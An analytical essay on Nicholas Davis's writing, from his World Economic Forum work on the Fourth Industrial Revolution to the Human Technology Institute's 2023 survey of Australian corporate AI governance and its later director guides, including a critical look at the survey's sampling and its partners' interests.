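# Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute and his writing on AI governance

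## Davis at the World Economic Forum and the Fourth Industrial Revolution, 2015–2019

Nicholas Davis is an Australian former commercial lawyer who co-directs the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney, where he is Industry Professor of Emerging Technology. He writes about AI governance, the rules, roles and checks by which a company or state decides how to build and use AI and who is accountable for it. Australians read him partly because of his positions. HTI works on policy, skills and tools for AI, and *Professor Nicholas Davis*, a speaker biography that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute carried in 2026, also lists him as a member of the Consultative Panel of ASIC, the federal corporate regulator. He also brought a developed view of technology and society to the Australian debate, most of which he had formed in Geneva.

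Davis earned degrees in arts and law at the University of Sydney and an MBA at Oxford, practised commercial law, and was a director at Oxford Investment Research. At the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, he was Head of Europe and then, from 2015 to 2019, Head of Society and Innovation and a member of the Executive Committee. Saïd Business School's profile *Nicholas Davis*, written after he left the Forum, describes him as running SWIFT Partners, a Swiss consultancy on emerging technologies, and teaching at Thunderbird School of Global Management and University College London. He then moved to Sydney to work at HTI.

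### The fourth revolution and the three before it

The Fourth Industrial Revolution is the Forum's name for a set of linked digital, physical and biological technologies that, in its view, are changing whole social systems. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, launched the phrase. Davis spent four years explaining it, sometimes alone and sometimes with Schwab or other colleagues.

Philbeck and Davis (2019) give the clearest short account in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article for Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs. Thomas Philbeck was then the Forum's head of technology, society and policy. Philbeck and Davis begin with steam power and mechanised production in eighteenth-century Britain. Electricity grids, the internal combustion engine and mass production followed between 1867 and 1914, dates they take from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. Computing came after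 the Second World War. They are interested less in the machines than in how each revolution changed the way people live and who holds power. They write that early factories raised output and also pushed women out of manufacturing work.

Each industrial revolution builds on the one before. Computers needed electricity and telecommunications, and the technologies of the fourth revolution depend on computers and networks. Philbeck and Davis call this new layer of innovation on top of digital foundations "epi-digital". Davis had already given an example in November 2015, in *5 ways of understanding the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Interest in gene editing surged partly because the CRISPR/Cas9 tool worked far better than earlier methods, but also because researchers could share information on global platforms and order RNA inputs and gene sequencing online, so many more of them could try it.

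Philbeck and Davis treat Industry 4.0, a German initiative of 2011 to 2015 that applied digital technology to manufacturing, as one part of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, though people often use the two terms as synonyms. A plant that networks its machines to cut downtime is an example of Industry 4.0. The Forum's term also covers what happens to the plant's workers and their town, as well as technologies such as neural implants that may never be used in factories.

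### Davis's five views

Davis wrote the 2015 article alone, for a general audience, shortly before Schwab's first book on the subject came out. He offered five ways of looking at the revolution, and they overlap a good deal.

In economic terms, the Fourth Industrial Revolution is a new cycle of growth built on sensors, robots and data analysis, and perhaps a way off fossil fuels, since firms that can track materials closely can waste less of them. It is also a convergence of the digital world, the physical world and the human body, which people used to think of as separate. On power, Davis said that digital markets give outsized rewards to a few "stars" and to platform owners, and he asked what robotised manufacturing would mean for India, where 47% of people still worked in agriculture. He added that governments can oppress citizens with the same technologies that citizens use to hold them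 to account. On work, he recommended training people in science, technology and design to work alongside machines, and putting more value on empathy, creativity and care, which economic statistics mostly miss.

Davis also argued that technology is socially constructed and that the words people use for it matter. Of these views, this one matters most for his later work. "Revolution" and "wave" suggest an outside force that people can only endure. He thought it would be a shame if that became the dominant story, because people choose every day which technologies to adopt, and companies that run global platforms and governments that can block or permit a technology make such choices on a much larger scale.

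This objection is odd in an article with "revolution" in its title and "wave" in its first heading. In the passage on power, Davis also wrote that the world had to stop "inevitable shifts" from producing unmanageable inequality. He therefore described change as both inevitable and chosen. These claims are consistent if people choose what form the change takes and who gains from it, which is probably what he meant, though he didn't say so explicitly.

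### Technologies and the values in them

The World Economic Forum published *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* in January 2018, crediting it to Klaus Schwab "with" Nicholas Davis. The Forum's announcement, *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade to the Way We Govern Technology* (2018), calls it Schwab's book, attributes the arguments to him and mentions Davis as co-author near the end. It is safest to treat the contents as joint and not to quote any one line as Davis's opinion.

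Schwab had announced the revolution in an earlier book. This one was a practical guide, drawing on more than 200 experts, to twelve areas of technology, including new kinds of computing, blockchain, AI and robotics, biotechnologies, neurotechnologies, geoengineering and space. Its main recommendation was "systems leadership", in which leaders work out the rules, norms, values and infrastructure for a technology while it is still developing. It also recommended "agile governance", in which governments work with other sectors to keep revising their rules at something like the speed of the companies they regulate.

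Reviewers preferred the book's explanations to its proposals. In *Technology and Humanity in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Flowers praised its well-structured overview of the technologies but found no new wisdom on how to align them with human values. In *Klaus Schwab with Nicholas Davis, Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Abhishek (2020) credited Schwab and Davis with asking what kinds of jobs were coming, such as temporary and "gig" work without the protections of full-time employment, and not only how many. But the book leaves out the politics that lets inequality grow and offers no remedy. On AI, it describes people and robots working better together without explaining how to make sure they do. These complaints are fair, because systems leadership depends on leaders who want to share the gains and is of little use where they don't.

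Seven months later Davis and two Forum colleagues returned to the subject of values in *Values, Ethics and Innovation* (Philbeck, Davis and Engtoft Larsen, 2018). They claim that technologies embody the values of the people who make them, and then shape the people who use them. They reject two views that they think most business leaders and policy makers hold: that technologies are mere tools, and that technological progress drives history and nobody can steer it.

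Some of their examples support this directly. The developers of the contraceptive pill meant it to give women more control over their bodies. The petrol car is different. Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol vehicles all looked like plausible replacements for the horse. Petrol won because investment, business models and politics favoured it. Engineers then concentrated on improving petrol engines, and cities were built around driving. Nobody designed the engine to produce suburban sprawl, which Philbeck and colleagues themselves attribute to collective choices such as tax incentives and the priority given to roads over mass transit. They conflate the claim that makers put their values into a design with the claim that societies lock themselves into systems no single maker planned. Lock-in seems the stronger argument for governing a technology early, since good intentions in the design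 team would not have prevented it.

The three authors discuss a difficulty with early governance known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody can be sure what it will do, but once its effects are plain, it is too embedded to change easily. They respond by attending to the process of development as well as the outcome, and cite European data protection law, which requires organisations to consider privacy from the first design stages onward. The white paper is more scholarly than the Forum's earlier output. Reviewing Schwab's 2016 book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* in The Conversation, a critic had complained that Schwab seemed unaware of decades of research on responsible innovation. The white paper draws on that kind of research, including work by the philosophers Peter-Paul Verbeek and Ibo van de Poel.

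### Four principles

In their 2019 article Philbeck and Davis boiled all this down to four principles for discussing technology in international affairs.

They ask governments, first, to focus on systems rather than on single technologies. One use of blockchain they mention is making government procurement more transparent. A tamper-resistant ledger will do that only if officials enter honest records and somebody with authority reads them, so a rule that covers only the ledger would miss most of the problem. They add that governing at this level takes a degree of "minimum viable understanding" of complex, fast-moving topics. They don't define the phrase, which echoes the start-up term "minimum viable product", but it amounts to the least a non-specialist must know about a technology to make sound decisions about it. Davis took the idea with him to HTI.

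Next, Philbeck and Davis argue that technologies should empower citizens and not direct them. They have in mind businesses that make money by manipulating behaviour at scale. The white paper had already raised the example of "slot-machine" techniques that keep people returning to mobile apps.

The third principle is to act collectively "by design, not by default", which means deliberately setting norms and standards before they become fixed. The internet is a partial precedent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, one of its main standards bodies, favours decentralised control and shared resources because they fit its community's values, and openly describes this as a choice. But engineers are a narrower group than the governments, industries and interest groups that Philbeck and Davis want involved.

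Finally, they want designers to treat values and ethics as a feature of a system, not a nuisance. In another example from the white paper, city officials planning a network of air-quality sensors might assume that every resident would welcome it, but homeowners in a poor district could reasonably worry that published readings would lower the value of their houses. It is a good example because the harm would come from accurate data and a well-meant project.

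### The critics

Philbeck and Davis called the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution "not especially academic", left the proper account of the past to historians, and described their principles as "deliberately normative". Academics have still criticized the idea.

The most direct criticism of the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution is historical. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, Moll (2023) traced each of the technologies most often listed as proof of the revolution back into the computing era. Blockchain goes back to a 1991 method for time-stamping documents. A precursor of the internet of things was a drinks machine that staff at Carnegie Mellon University wired up in the early 1980s so they could check its stock from their desks. AI as a research field dates from the 1950s. Moll, who works at the University of the Witwatersrand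 in Johannesburg, concludes that all of these technologies are gradual extensions of the third industrial revolution.

Moll can't rule out a fourth industrial revolution just by showing that its technologies grew out of older ones. Philbeck and Davis say outright that they did, and Schwab defined the revolution by the fusion of digital, physical and biological technologies, whatever the age of each. Moll argues that technologies converge in every era, and he finds very little evidence of a grand convergence now. But his evidence on AI is old. The journal accepted his article in July 2022, and its examples of AI are things like the Perceptron of 1957, IBM's chess computer of 1997 and early chatbots. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, reached a mass public a few months later. Moll's survey can't settle whether generative AI makes a fourth revolution or a late stage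 of the third, which is partly a matter of definition.

Other critics focus more on how the phrase affects people who hear it. Moll (2022), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, treats it as an ideology that leads people to credit social change to technology and forget political will. Morgan (2019), in *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?*, argues that talk of the revolution makes people anxious and passive, even though nobody has set out to defend technological determinism, the belief that technology determines the future by itself. Morgan calls this "quasi-determinism". Barton would reject the whole concept as determinist.

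Davis's own texts only partly support the charge of determinism. He objected to the vocabulary in 2015, and in 2018 he and his co-authors called it a mistake to believe that technology is unstoppable. Both count against calling him a determinist. Morgan's version of the charge still holds, because it concerns the effect of the framing rather than what its promoters believe. Davis had warned about that effect himself, then kept using the name "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for four years.

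In *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an opinion piece for the South African news site Daily Maverick, Jeremy Baskin of the University of Melbourne and Kasper Schiølin of Harvard compare how Denmark and South Africa responded to the idea. South Africa has about ten times as many people as Denmark and roughly the same GDP, but both governments responded in nearly the same way, with high-level commissions and partnerships with the Forum. On one measure in the Forum's index of readiness for future production, which relies heavily on surveys of executives, Denmark scored 7.20 and South Africa 5.02. Baskin and Schiølin see an elite vision presented as an inevitable future, with democracy reduced to consulting "stakeholders" who are already privileged. Their criticism applies strongly to the principle of acting collectively, because Philbeck and Davis want a wide range of responsible stakeholders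 to deliberate but don't say who picks them or what happens when they disagree.

Davis could partly defend the concept by arguing that a tool for thinking need not be good history. He and Philbeck offered it as a way to prompt collective action, and refuting the timeline would not undermine their four principles. But the concept's urgency comes from the word "fourth", which implies that the present changes resemble the earlier revolutions. That is a factual claim, so it can be refuted even if the concept is called normative.

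### The 47% estimate

In the 2015 article, Davis cited an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk from digitisation and automation. He added that people expected "this shift" over the next 20 years, within one generation instead of three or four. For comparison, he said that farming employed 41% of the US labour force in 1900 and 4% in 1970.

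So farming's share fell by 37 percentage points in 70 years, or about half a point a year. A fall of 47 points in 20 years would be more than four times as fast. At an even pace, nearly a quarter of the US jobs of 2015 would have disappeared by the end of 2025. US unemployment gives no sign of losses on that scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it between 4 and 5% in every month of 2025 for which it published a rate. But this is weak evidence, because people who lose one job often find another, so unemployment can stay low while whole occupations shrink. The 20 years also run to 2035, and change may not come at an even pace.

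The larger problem is that Davis moved from "at high risk" to "this shift", presenting an estimate of exposure as a dated prediction of mass job loss. Frey and Osborne rated occupations by how far computers could technically take over the work. They did not predict how many jobs employers would cut, which also depends on wages, law and what customers will accept. Halfway to Davis's date, job losses were well behind what his wording implied, though low unemployment cannot refute the original estimate of exposure.

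The Forum's 2018 *Future of Jobs* report instead forecast a net gain of 58 million jobs, with 75 million lost and 133 million created. Moll objects that the researchers had asked senior managers about hopes for their own companies and then generalised to the world. He contrasts the forecast with International Labour Organization figures for 2019, when about 2 billion of the world's 3.3 billion workers were in informal work. Informal work on that scale is much older than modern AI, so the figure can't show what automation did. But it is relevant to an issue Schwab and Davis had raised in their book, the protections that come with the jobs people do get.

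## The Human Technology Institute and its 2023 study of how Australian companies govern AI

Davis founded HTI with Edward Santow, a human rights lawyer. Santow was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and led the commission's work on AI, according to UN Global Compact's *Ed Santow*. In September 2021 he moved to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) to lead what UTS (2021) described as a major initiative to build the country's strategic capability in AI. Ed Husic, then the federal minister for industry and science, spoke at HTI's launch on 18 October 2022, UTS (2022) reported. Within weeks, UTS (2022) announced that the statistician Sally Cripps would join Davis and Santow in running the institute.

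The Human Technology Institute (HTI) lists Cripps as director of technology, Davis as director of strategy and operations, and Santow as director of policy and governance in *Our team*. These titles only loosely match what each of them writes about, since Davis is the second author of HTI's main study of corporate governance.

At the launch, Davis (2022) explained the institute's purpose by describing his work in 2020, when he led innovation strategy for Gavi, the alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. He had looked at technologies, including AI, that might help deliver Covid vaccines. Many came with accuracy claims that nobody had verified in the field, or tied the buyer to one vendor. He concluded that the benefits of new technology tend to go to the well-off and the dangers to the vulnerable, and said HTI existed to challenge that. He gave its skills "lab" the task of spreading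 the "minimum viable understanding" he had written about in 2019.

### Who pays for the research

HTI's AI Corporate Governance Program began in September 2022. It does research and produces guidance for company directors and executives who use AI. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy set up by the mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, funds the program. *Awareness to Action*, HTI's review of the program, announced in August 2025 (UTS, 2025), says the work would not have been possible without Minderoo's funding, which continues for 2025–2027.

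The programme also has three advisory partners: the software company Atlassian, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They provide expertise, legal advice and what the review calls "engagement with company directors". This engagement affects how far the survey results can be trusted.

UTS's *The human implications of corporate use of AI* (2023) records a June 2023 webinar in which Davis explained why he started with companies. By his figures, private firms manage about 90% of major AI research and more than 95% of the AI applications people meet in daily life. He wanted to know how authority and management worked inside those firms.

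### What the survey found

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) published *The State of AI Governance in Australia* on 31 May 2023. Lauren Solomon, who ran the programme until April 2024, is the lead author and Davis is her co-author. HTI surveyed 268 non-executive directors and senior executives, whom it calls "corporate leaders", held workshops with 50 directors and interviewed 30 people. It did the research between December 2022 and April 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when generative AI was just reaching companies' staff.

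The table converts the main percentages into numbers of respondents, assuming that all 268 answered each question. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if HTI had drawn its respondents at random.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number of people | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation uses AI or plans to | 64% | 172 of 268 | 58–70% |
| Organisation uses AI now | 45% | 121 of 268 | 39–51% |
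| Organisation has an AI strategy | 10% | 27 of 268 | 7–14% |
| Current users that claim a risk assessment | 46% | 55 of 120 | 37–55% |
| People questioned directly who reported a structured governance system | 5% | 4 of 80 | 2–12% |

Samples of this size can support the broad claims. AI strategies were rare among the people HTI reached, and sampling error couldn't plausibly account for the difference between 10% and a majority. But the sample is too small to show whether more or fewer than half of the companies using AI assessed its risks, because the range for that figure is 37 to 55%. It is also too small for comparing industries. If the about 120 current users were spread evenly across ten industries, each industry would have 12 people, and one person's answer would change its result by eight points.

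The last two rows show that more companies claimed to govern AI than could describe how they did it. Nearly half of current users said they had some kind of risk assessment, but when HTI questioned 80 people directly, only four described a structured system. Both results can be true, because a company can have some kind of risk assessment without having a structured system. In the webinar, Davis said that about a third of current users had some form of assessment or governance system. He didn't explain how this relates to the 46%, but it is also well above four in 80.

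The governance they described was often minimal. Some of Australia's biggest corporations recorded their AI risk controls in an Excel spreadsheet. Others sent AI projects through ordinary IT approval, or to legal and privacy teams that had no training in the technology. Davis coined the term "guru-led governance" for another common arrangement, in which everyone asks the one colleague who knows about AI whether a project should go ahead. He found it at one of the world's largest technology companies. The spreadsheet seems the least serious of these problems, since a plain list reviewed every month is more useful than an expensive system that nobody opens. A company that relies on a guru has no check on that person's decisions and no plan for replacing them if they resign.

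Directors and executives also disagreed about whether AI was on their organisation's risk register, the list of dangers that management tracks and reports to the board. Among directors, 35% said it was, compared with 12% of executives. If each group had 134 people, that is about 47 directors and 16 executives, a gap too wide to be due to chance. The directors may sit on the boards of larger companies than the executives work for, which could explain the difference. If the two groups came from similar companies, then either some directors wrongly believed AI was on the register or some executives didn't know that it was.

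### Who answered, and who might gain

HTI presents the 64% as a share of Australian organisations, but it counted individual leaders. Its sample of 268 people whose organisations have boards and senior executive teams provides little evidence about small businesses, which make up 98% of Australian businesses according to the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025).

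HTI's programme review gives the best clue to how it found its respondents. According to the review, HTI gathered insights from 400 directors and executives through surveys, interviews and workshops, and worked with KPMG's Board Leadership Centre on a series of AI workshops. The survey, workshops and interviews of the 2023 report add up to 348 people, and in its publicity at the time HTI put the number at "more than 300". If KPMG's contacts also supplied many of the survey responses, the sample leans towards companies large enough to deal with KPMG and leaders interested enough in AI to take part. That would probably make the figure for AI use higher than the national one. The effect on the governance figures is harder to guess. Such companies may be better run than most, or their directors may have taken part because they knew they had a problem.

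The partners also have something to gain. KPMG and Gilbert + Tobin advise companies on risk and law, so they may win business when boards decide that their AI governance is poor. Atlassian sells software with AI in it and benefits when boards decide that AI is worth having if properly managed. The report reaches both conclusions. None of this shows that the partners influenced the findings, and the main funder was a foundation with no consulting arm. But the programme has not kept much distance from its partners. In April 2024 it published case studies of three organisations at the frontier of what it calls human-centred AI: Telstra, its partner KPMG, and HTI's own university, UTS.

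The figure for AI use could also be too low, because leaders can only report what they know about. The Human Technology Institute says most of the 268 leaders did not know where and how their organisations were using AI. Davis said in the webinar that he could not find an organisation without AI use once he counted what employees did in their day-to-day work. So 64% is better read as the share of leaders who knew of AI use or plans than as the share of organisations using or planning to use AI.

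### Three sources of harm

Solomon and Davis distinguish harm from risk. A harm happens to a person or group and is often irreversible. Companies use "risk" to mean a possible loss to the organisation, perhaps years away and measured in dollars. Davis credited this distinction to Solomon and called it "her deep insight". He said executives who talk only about risk can lose sight of the human being.

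The report then sorts harms by where they start, because the leaders HTI spoke to had only a long, unorganized list of things that might go wrong.

An AI system can fail by performing badly, as when it gives poor investment advice, or by making errors that affect one group more than others, as when a credit model scores women lower. Attackers may also extract its training data.

People can also use a system that works well to mislead or attack others. Davis's example was Trivago, the hotel-comparison site. Its advertising promised to find the cheapest room, but its ranking favoured hotels that paid it more. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

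The third source is overuse of AI, or its use where nobody needed it. In these cases the system works and nobody means any harm. Davis asked whether a shop needs to record the licence plate of every car in its car park and match it to a loyalty card. He thought Australian law didn't properly cover that question.

This scheme is useful because each source needs a different remedy. Testing can catch a biased model, but Trivago's ranking would have passed because it did what the company wanted. The hard part is classifying real cases, such as Robodebt, the report's main cautionary example.

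From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and lived on benefits with no other income, the scheme still assumed they earned $1,000 a fortnight in the second half. They appeared to have been overpaid and had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. Five weeks after HTI's study came out, a royal commission reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

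Sophie Farthing, who headed HTI's policy lab, said in the webinar that Robodebt was less about machine learning than about oversight, and she was right. The software averaged incomes as its designers intended, but the law did not allow officials to establish debts this way. Robodebt therefore fits better under inappropriate or reckless use than under malfunction in the ordinary sense. Testing the program against its specification would have found nothing wrong, so someone with authority had to ask whether the specification was lawful and act on the answer.

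The scheme serves as a warning to companies only by analogy, since a government department ran it and no board of directors was involved. To illustrate a company's own losses, Davis used a more commercial example in the webinar, a chatbot called Tessa that an American helpline brought in as it let its human staff go, and then switched off. He described the helpline as a suicide-prevention service, but it belonged to the National Eating Disorders Association, and Tessa had been giving out dieting advice. The mistake doesn't undermine his point that a bad service loses users, may break the law and attracts bad publicity, often at the same time.

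### Why principles are not enough

Many organisations first responded to AI by adopting ethics principles. The Australian government had published eight voluntary ones in 2019. The report finds such principles insufficient. An organisation can commit to fairness without deciding who will test a recruitment model, how large a gap between men and women is too large, or who can switch the model off.

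Later evidence is consistent with these findings. In the Australian Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey that the Human Technology Institute (HTI) cites in its review, 78% of organisations said their use of AI was in line with responsible practices, but 29% said they had implemented such practices. At HTI's January 2024 symposium, about 90 invited specialists reported that organisations gave most attention to principles and policies, and found it harder to monitor AI systems and involve the people those systems affect.

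Principles such as fairness can be a starting point for a company that also adopts practical measures to apply them. Commonwealth Bank, describing its own practices to the Governance Institute of Australia, said it runs more than 2,000 machine-learning models under a principles-based framework. It said it also gives the people who build them a toolkit and continuously monitors the models' performance.

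### The director's personal duty

Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires each director and officer to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same position at a company in the same circumstances. It doesn't mention AI, but it applies because of how companies now use AI. If a company relies on AI to choose staff or deal with customers, a serious error could do the company great harm, so a reasonable director would find out who manages that risk. A director who never asks may be in breach. The duty falls on the individual and not just the company, and ASIC can ask a court to fine or disqualify a director who breaches it.

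Davis compared AI with cybersecurity, which many directors already saw as part of their duties. Many of the non-executive directors he spoke to did not yet see AI that way. Neither they nor the executives understood much about the AI inside services their companies bought from other firms, though a company may still be legally responsible for a system it doesn't control.

Section 180 protects directors who make an honest business judgement after taking reasonable steps to inform themselves, even if the judgement turns out to be wrong. A board that makes a poor decision about an AI system after looking into it is therefore much safer legally than one that never looked into it.

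The more serious limit is that directors owe this duty to the company. A woman whom a biased model turns down for a loan can't use section 180 against the board. Her loss counts only to the extent that it could expose the company to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business. Solomon separated harm from risk so that people like her would not be overlooked, but the legal argument most likely to get a director's attention is about risk. Other laws protect her more directly, including those on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. Solomon listed them in UTS's *Corporate leaders take note* (2023) to show that AI was not operating in a "regulatory Wild West".

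### The four recommended actions

The report recommends that corporate leaders build strategic expertise in AI, adopt an AI strategy, set up a proper governance system, and create a "human-centred culture".

Directors need enough expertise to know when AI is appropriate and how to oversee it, which many told HTI their organisations could not do. They don't need to become data scientists. The strategy should set out how much risk the company will accept, which Davis said was board members' biggest request. A governance system designed for AI would replace the spreadsheets and gurus. Culture matters because frontline staff see errors first. If a customer complains about a strange decision, a trained employee may recognise a fault that affects thousands of people, rather than just apologising and moving on.

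These are sensible proposals, and the survey found that most of the companies HTI reached had not carried them out. But it doesn't show that the proposals work, because HTI did not compare harm at companies that had an AI strategy with harm at companies that had none. Only about 27 companies had one, which is hardly enough for such a comparison. Davis based his claim about culture on experience in workplace safety and financial services, which is reasonable, but that evidence comes from outside AI governance.

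### Surveys since 2023

The Governance Institute of Australia, a professional body, surveyed 344 people for its 2025 report. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation used AI, twice the 45% in HTI's survey. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and use surely rose, but it may not have doubled. HTI surveyed directors and senior executives, while the Governance Institute surveyed people in a wide range of roles, who are more likely to know about a tool that only one team uses. Nearly half of the Governance Institute's respondents said AI was confined to one business function.

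The two surveys also measured different parts of governance. HTI asked about strategies, risk assessments and risk registers. The Governance Institute's headline results covered training and returns: almost half of respondents had received no AI training, 64% said their organisation had yet to offer any, and 93% of those who answered the question could not effectively measure the returns on their AI investments. The training figures fit HTI's finding that leaders lacked skills, but they can't show whether more companies now have a working system for controlling AI, which was the weakest point in 2023. The Governance Institute survey's sponsors also had interests of their own, as they included the accounting and advisory firm PKF, and Diligent, which sells governance software to boards.

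HTI's impression from workshops with more than 200 directors and executives in late 2024 was that understanding of AI's risks and the law had improved and larger organisations were investing heavily, but many firms were still at an early stage. In 2026, HTI and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published a new edition of AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*, whose foreword describes AI as increasingly embedded in core business processes and decisions.

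## Advice to boards and employers on adopting AI, 2023–2026

In their 2023 report, Solomon and Davis also explained generative AI to company leaders, identifying five characteristics that make it both useful and fallible. A model learns from a vast amount of training data, including any errors and prejudices in it. Anyone who can type a request can use it. It is flexible, so the same model can draft a contract or write code. It produces fluent text whether or not the text is accurate. It also has emergent abilities, which appear as models grow although nobody programmed them in.

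The immediate problem for employers was that AI tools were easy enough for staff to use without waiting for the IT department. Solomon and Davis warned of shadow AI, employees' use of AI tools at work without authorisation. The 2024 guide for directors by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) and HTI cites a 2023 poll of IT governance professionals in Australia and New Zealand. Of those polled, 63% reported that employees used generative AI, while only 36% of organisations expressly permitted it, so at least 27% of respondents worked somewhere that staff used it without express permission.

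Solomon and Davis advised employers to give staff a secure place to experiment with AI, with clear limits. The 2024 guide treats a long-term ban on all AI as a red flag, since some employees will use AI on their own devices anyway. KPMG Australia already had such a place in KymChat, an internal system launched in March 2023 that keeps client data inside KPMG's environment and limits each employee to data relevant to their work.

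### From chatbots to agents

Much of the 2023 account still holds. In the 2026 edition of their guide, AICD and HTI still warn about biased data, shadow AI and "hallucinations", the fluent but false answers that generative AI sometimes gives. AI is now even easier to use than Solomon and Davis described. Suppliers build it into ordinary office software, sometimes without clearly telling the customer, so employees can use it without looking for it.

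AI agents have made the advice about experimenting out of date. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software. In late 2025 HTI surveyed 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers, and 32.5% reported at least one use of agents in their organisation. Shaw (2026) introduced the new edition in *Governing AI in the agentic era*, describing a move "from chatbots to autonomous agents" in only two years.

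The 2023 advice suits a tool that writes text for a person to read. If a chatbot drafts an email with the wrong price, the employee can catch the mistake before sending it. An agent may send the email, change the customer's record and start on the next customer before anyone notices. A secure workspace stops confidential data from leaking, but it doesn't prevent these mistakes. The 2026 guide therefore recommends that companies write down which tasks an agent may perform, restrict what it can read or change, and keep a log of its actions. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) also argues that governance designed for generative AI has to change for agents.

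### The directors' guide and its eight elements

AICD and HTI published their first guide, along with an introduction to AI, on 12 June 2024, according to the Human Technology Institute's *Governance of AI*. Davis signed the foreword with Mark Rigotti, AICD's chief executive, and wrote the guide with Solomon and Llewellyn Spink, a lawyer at HTI. The guide is mainly for directors of Australia's 300 largest listed companies. For each of eight elements, it gives directors steps to take, questions to ask, and amber or red warnings for poor answers from management. For instance, management gets a red warning if it can't say where the company uses AI.

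The table applies the elements to an imaginary retailer that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. Management would do most of the work listed in the last column, and the board would check that management had done it.

| Element | What the board does | The retailer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities | Settles who decides on AI and who answers for it | The head of customer service owns the chatbot and answers to the board for it |
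| Governance structures | Chooses a committee to oversee AI and decides how often management reports | The risk committee gets a report every quarter |
| People, skills and culture | Checks training and asks how AI will affect jobs | Call-centre staff learn to take over failed conversations and hear what will happen to their jobs |
| Principles, policies and strategy | Ties AI to a business purpose and turns principles into rules | The company wants shorter waits, and bars the chatbot from promising refunds |
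| Practices, processes and controls | Sets the risk it will accept; requires impact assessments and checks on suppliers | Staff test the chatbot on real past complaints before trusting the supplier's accuracy figures |
| Supporting infrastructure | Asks for an inventory of AI systems and sound data and security rules | The chatbot reads the current refund policy and can't open other customers' orders |
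| Stakeholder engagement and impact assessment | Finds out how AI affects people and whether they can appeal | Customers with limited English try it first, and anyone can ask for a human |
| Monitoring, reporting and evaluation | Sets measures of performance and considers an audit | Managers track wrong answers and switch the chatbot off above an agreed rate |

The guide tells boards not to cherry-pick among the elements, and the example shows why. If the retailer shortens its refund period in April and nobody updates the chatbot's data, a system that passed every test in March will start misleading customers. Only monitoring would catch this. The retailer couldn't blame the software either. The 2026 edition cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's claim that it wasn't responsible for misleading statements by its website's chatbot.

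Small organisations need much less AI governance than large ones. The 2026 AICD and HTI checklist for small firms and charities lists over-reliance on outside suppliers and shadow AI (staff using unapproved tools) among the main risks. It suggests that these organisations make one senior leader accountable, approve AI uses in proportion to their likely effect, and restrict the use of unapproved tools with sensitive data. They may not need a committee or formal documents. A small shop would probably rent its chatbot and couldn't inspect the model, but the owner could still test it with twenty common questions.

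The 2026 edition also replaces the eight elements with a four-part "operating model" of strategy, structure, practices and enablers such as skills and technology. Most of the old content remains under the new headings. Monitoring no longer has its own heading, which is a pity because specialists at HTI's 2024 symposium had named it as one of the hardest parts of AI governance.

Accountability for AI also needs work. When HTI asked leaders in its 2025 survey which roles were primarily responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI, 52.9% named the chief executive, 46.1% a technology executive, 31.8% a legal or compliance executive, 23.4% a risk executive and 21.8% the board. These add up to 176%, so respondents named nearly two roles each on average. Some companies may share the responsibility sensibly, but others probably haven't decided who holds it.

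### Telstra and the paperwork objection

Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, was the 2024 guide's main example of good structure. In 2019 it created a register of AI uses and a review body, the Risk Council for AI and Data. Employees assessed the likely impact of each proposed use, and any use rated above low impact went to the council, which met every fortnight and drew on legal, privacy, security and other staff. The council passed the riskiest cases to a group of executives. According to the Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024) of Telstra, the final step in this process is a committee that briefs the board twice a year.

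By 2026 Telstra had replaced the council because it duplicated other checks and people doubted that it could handle many more proposals. The new AI Risk Oversight Council looks only at risks specific to AI and leaves privacy and cyber security to existing teams. According to the Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026), it meets weekly and discusses early ideas informally, separately from formal approvals. If proposals arrive evenly, the weekly schedule alone cuts the average wait for a meeting from seven days to three and a half. Telstra also rewrote its forms in plain English and required staff to complete training before using Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Telstra says in *Building Trust in the Age of AI* that every AI system it introduces has a named owner.

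These changes bear on an obvious objection to HTI's guidance, that it mostly produces paperwork. The 2024 guide suggests 27 steps under its eight elements, and a board could complete them all without learning whether the company's chatbot gives customers accurate information.

In its 2025 review of the programme, the Human Technology Institute (HTI) acknowledges that people sometimes see AI governance as too complex or burdensome, but says it "can be relatively simple and is achievable". Its case studies give this claim some support. Atlassian, one of HTI's advisory partners, found that long forms put staff off and that people were more likely to complete a shorter one accurately and without help. HTI's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) describes how Canteen, a charity for young people affected by cancer, is adapting its existing functions to AI instead of building parallel ones.

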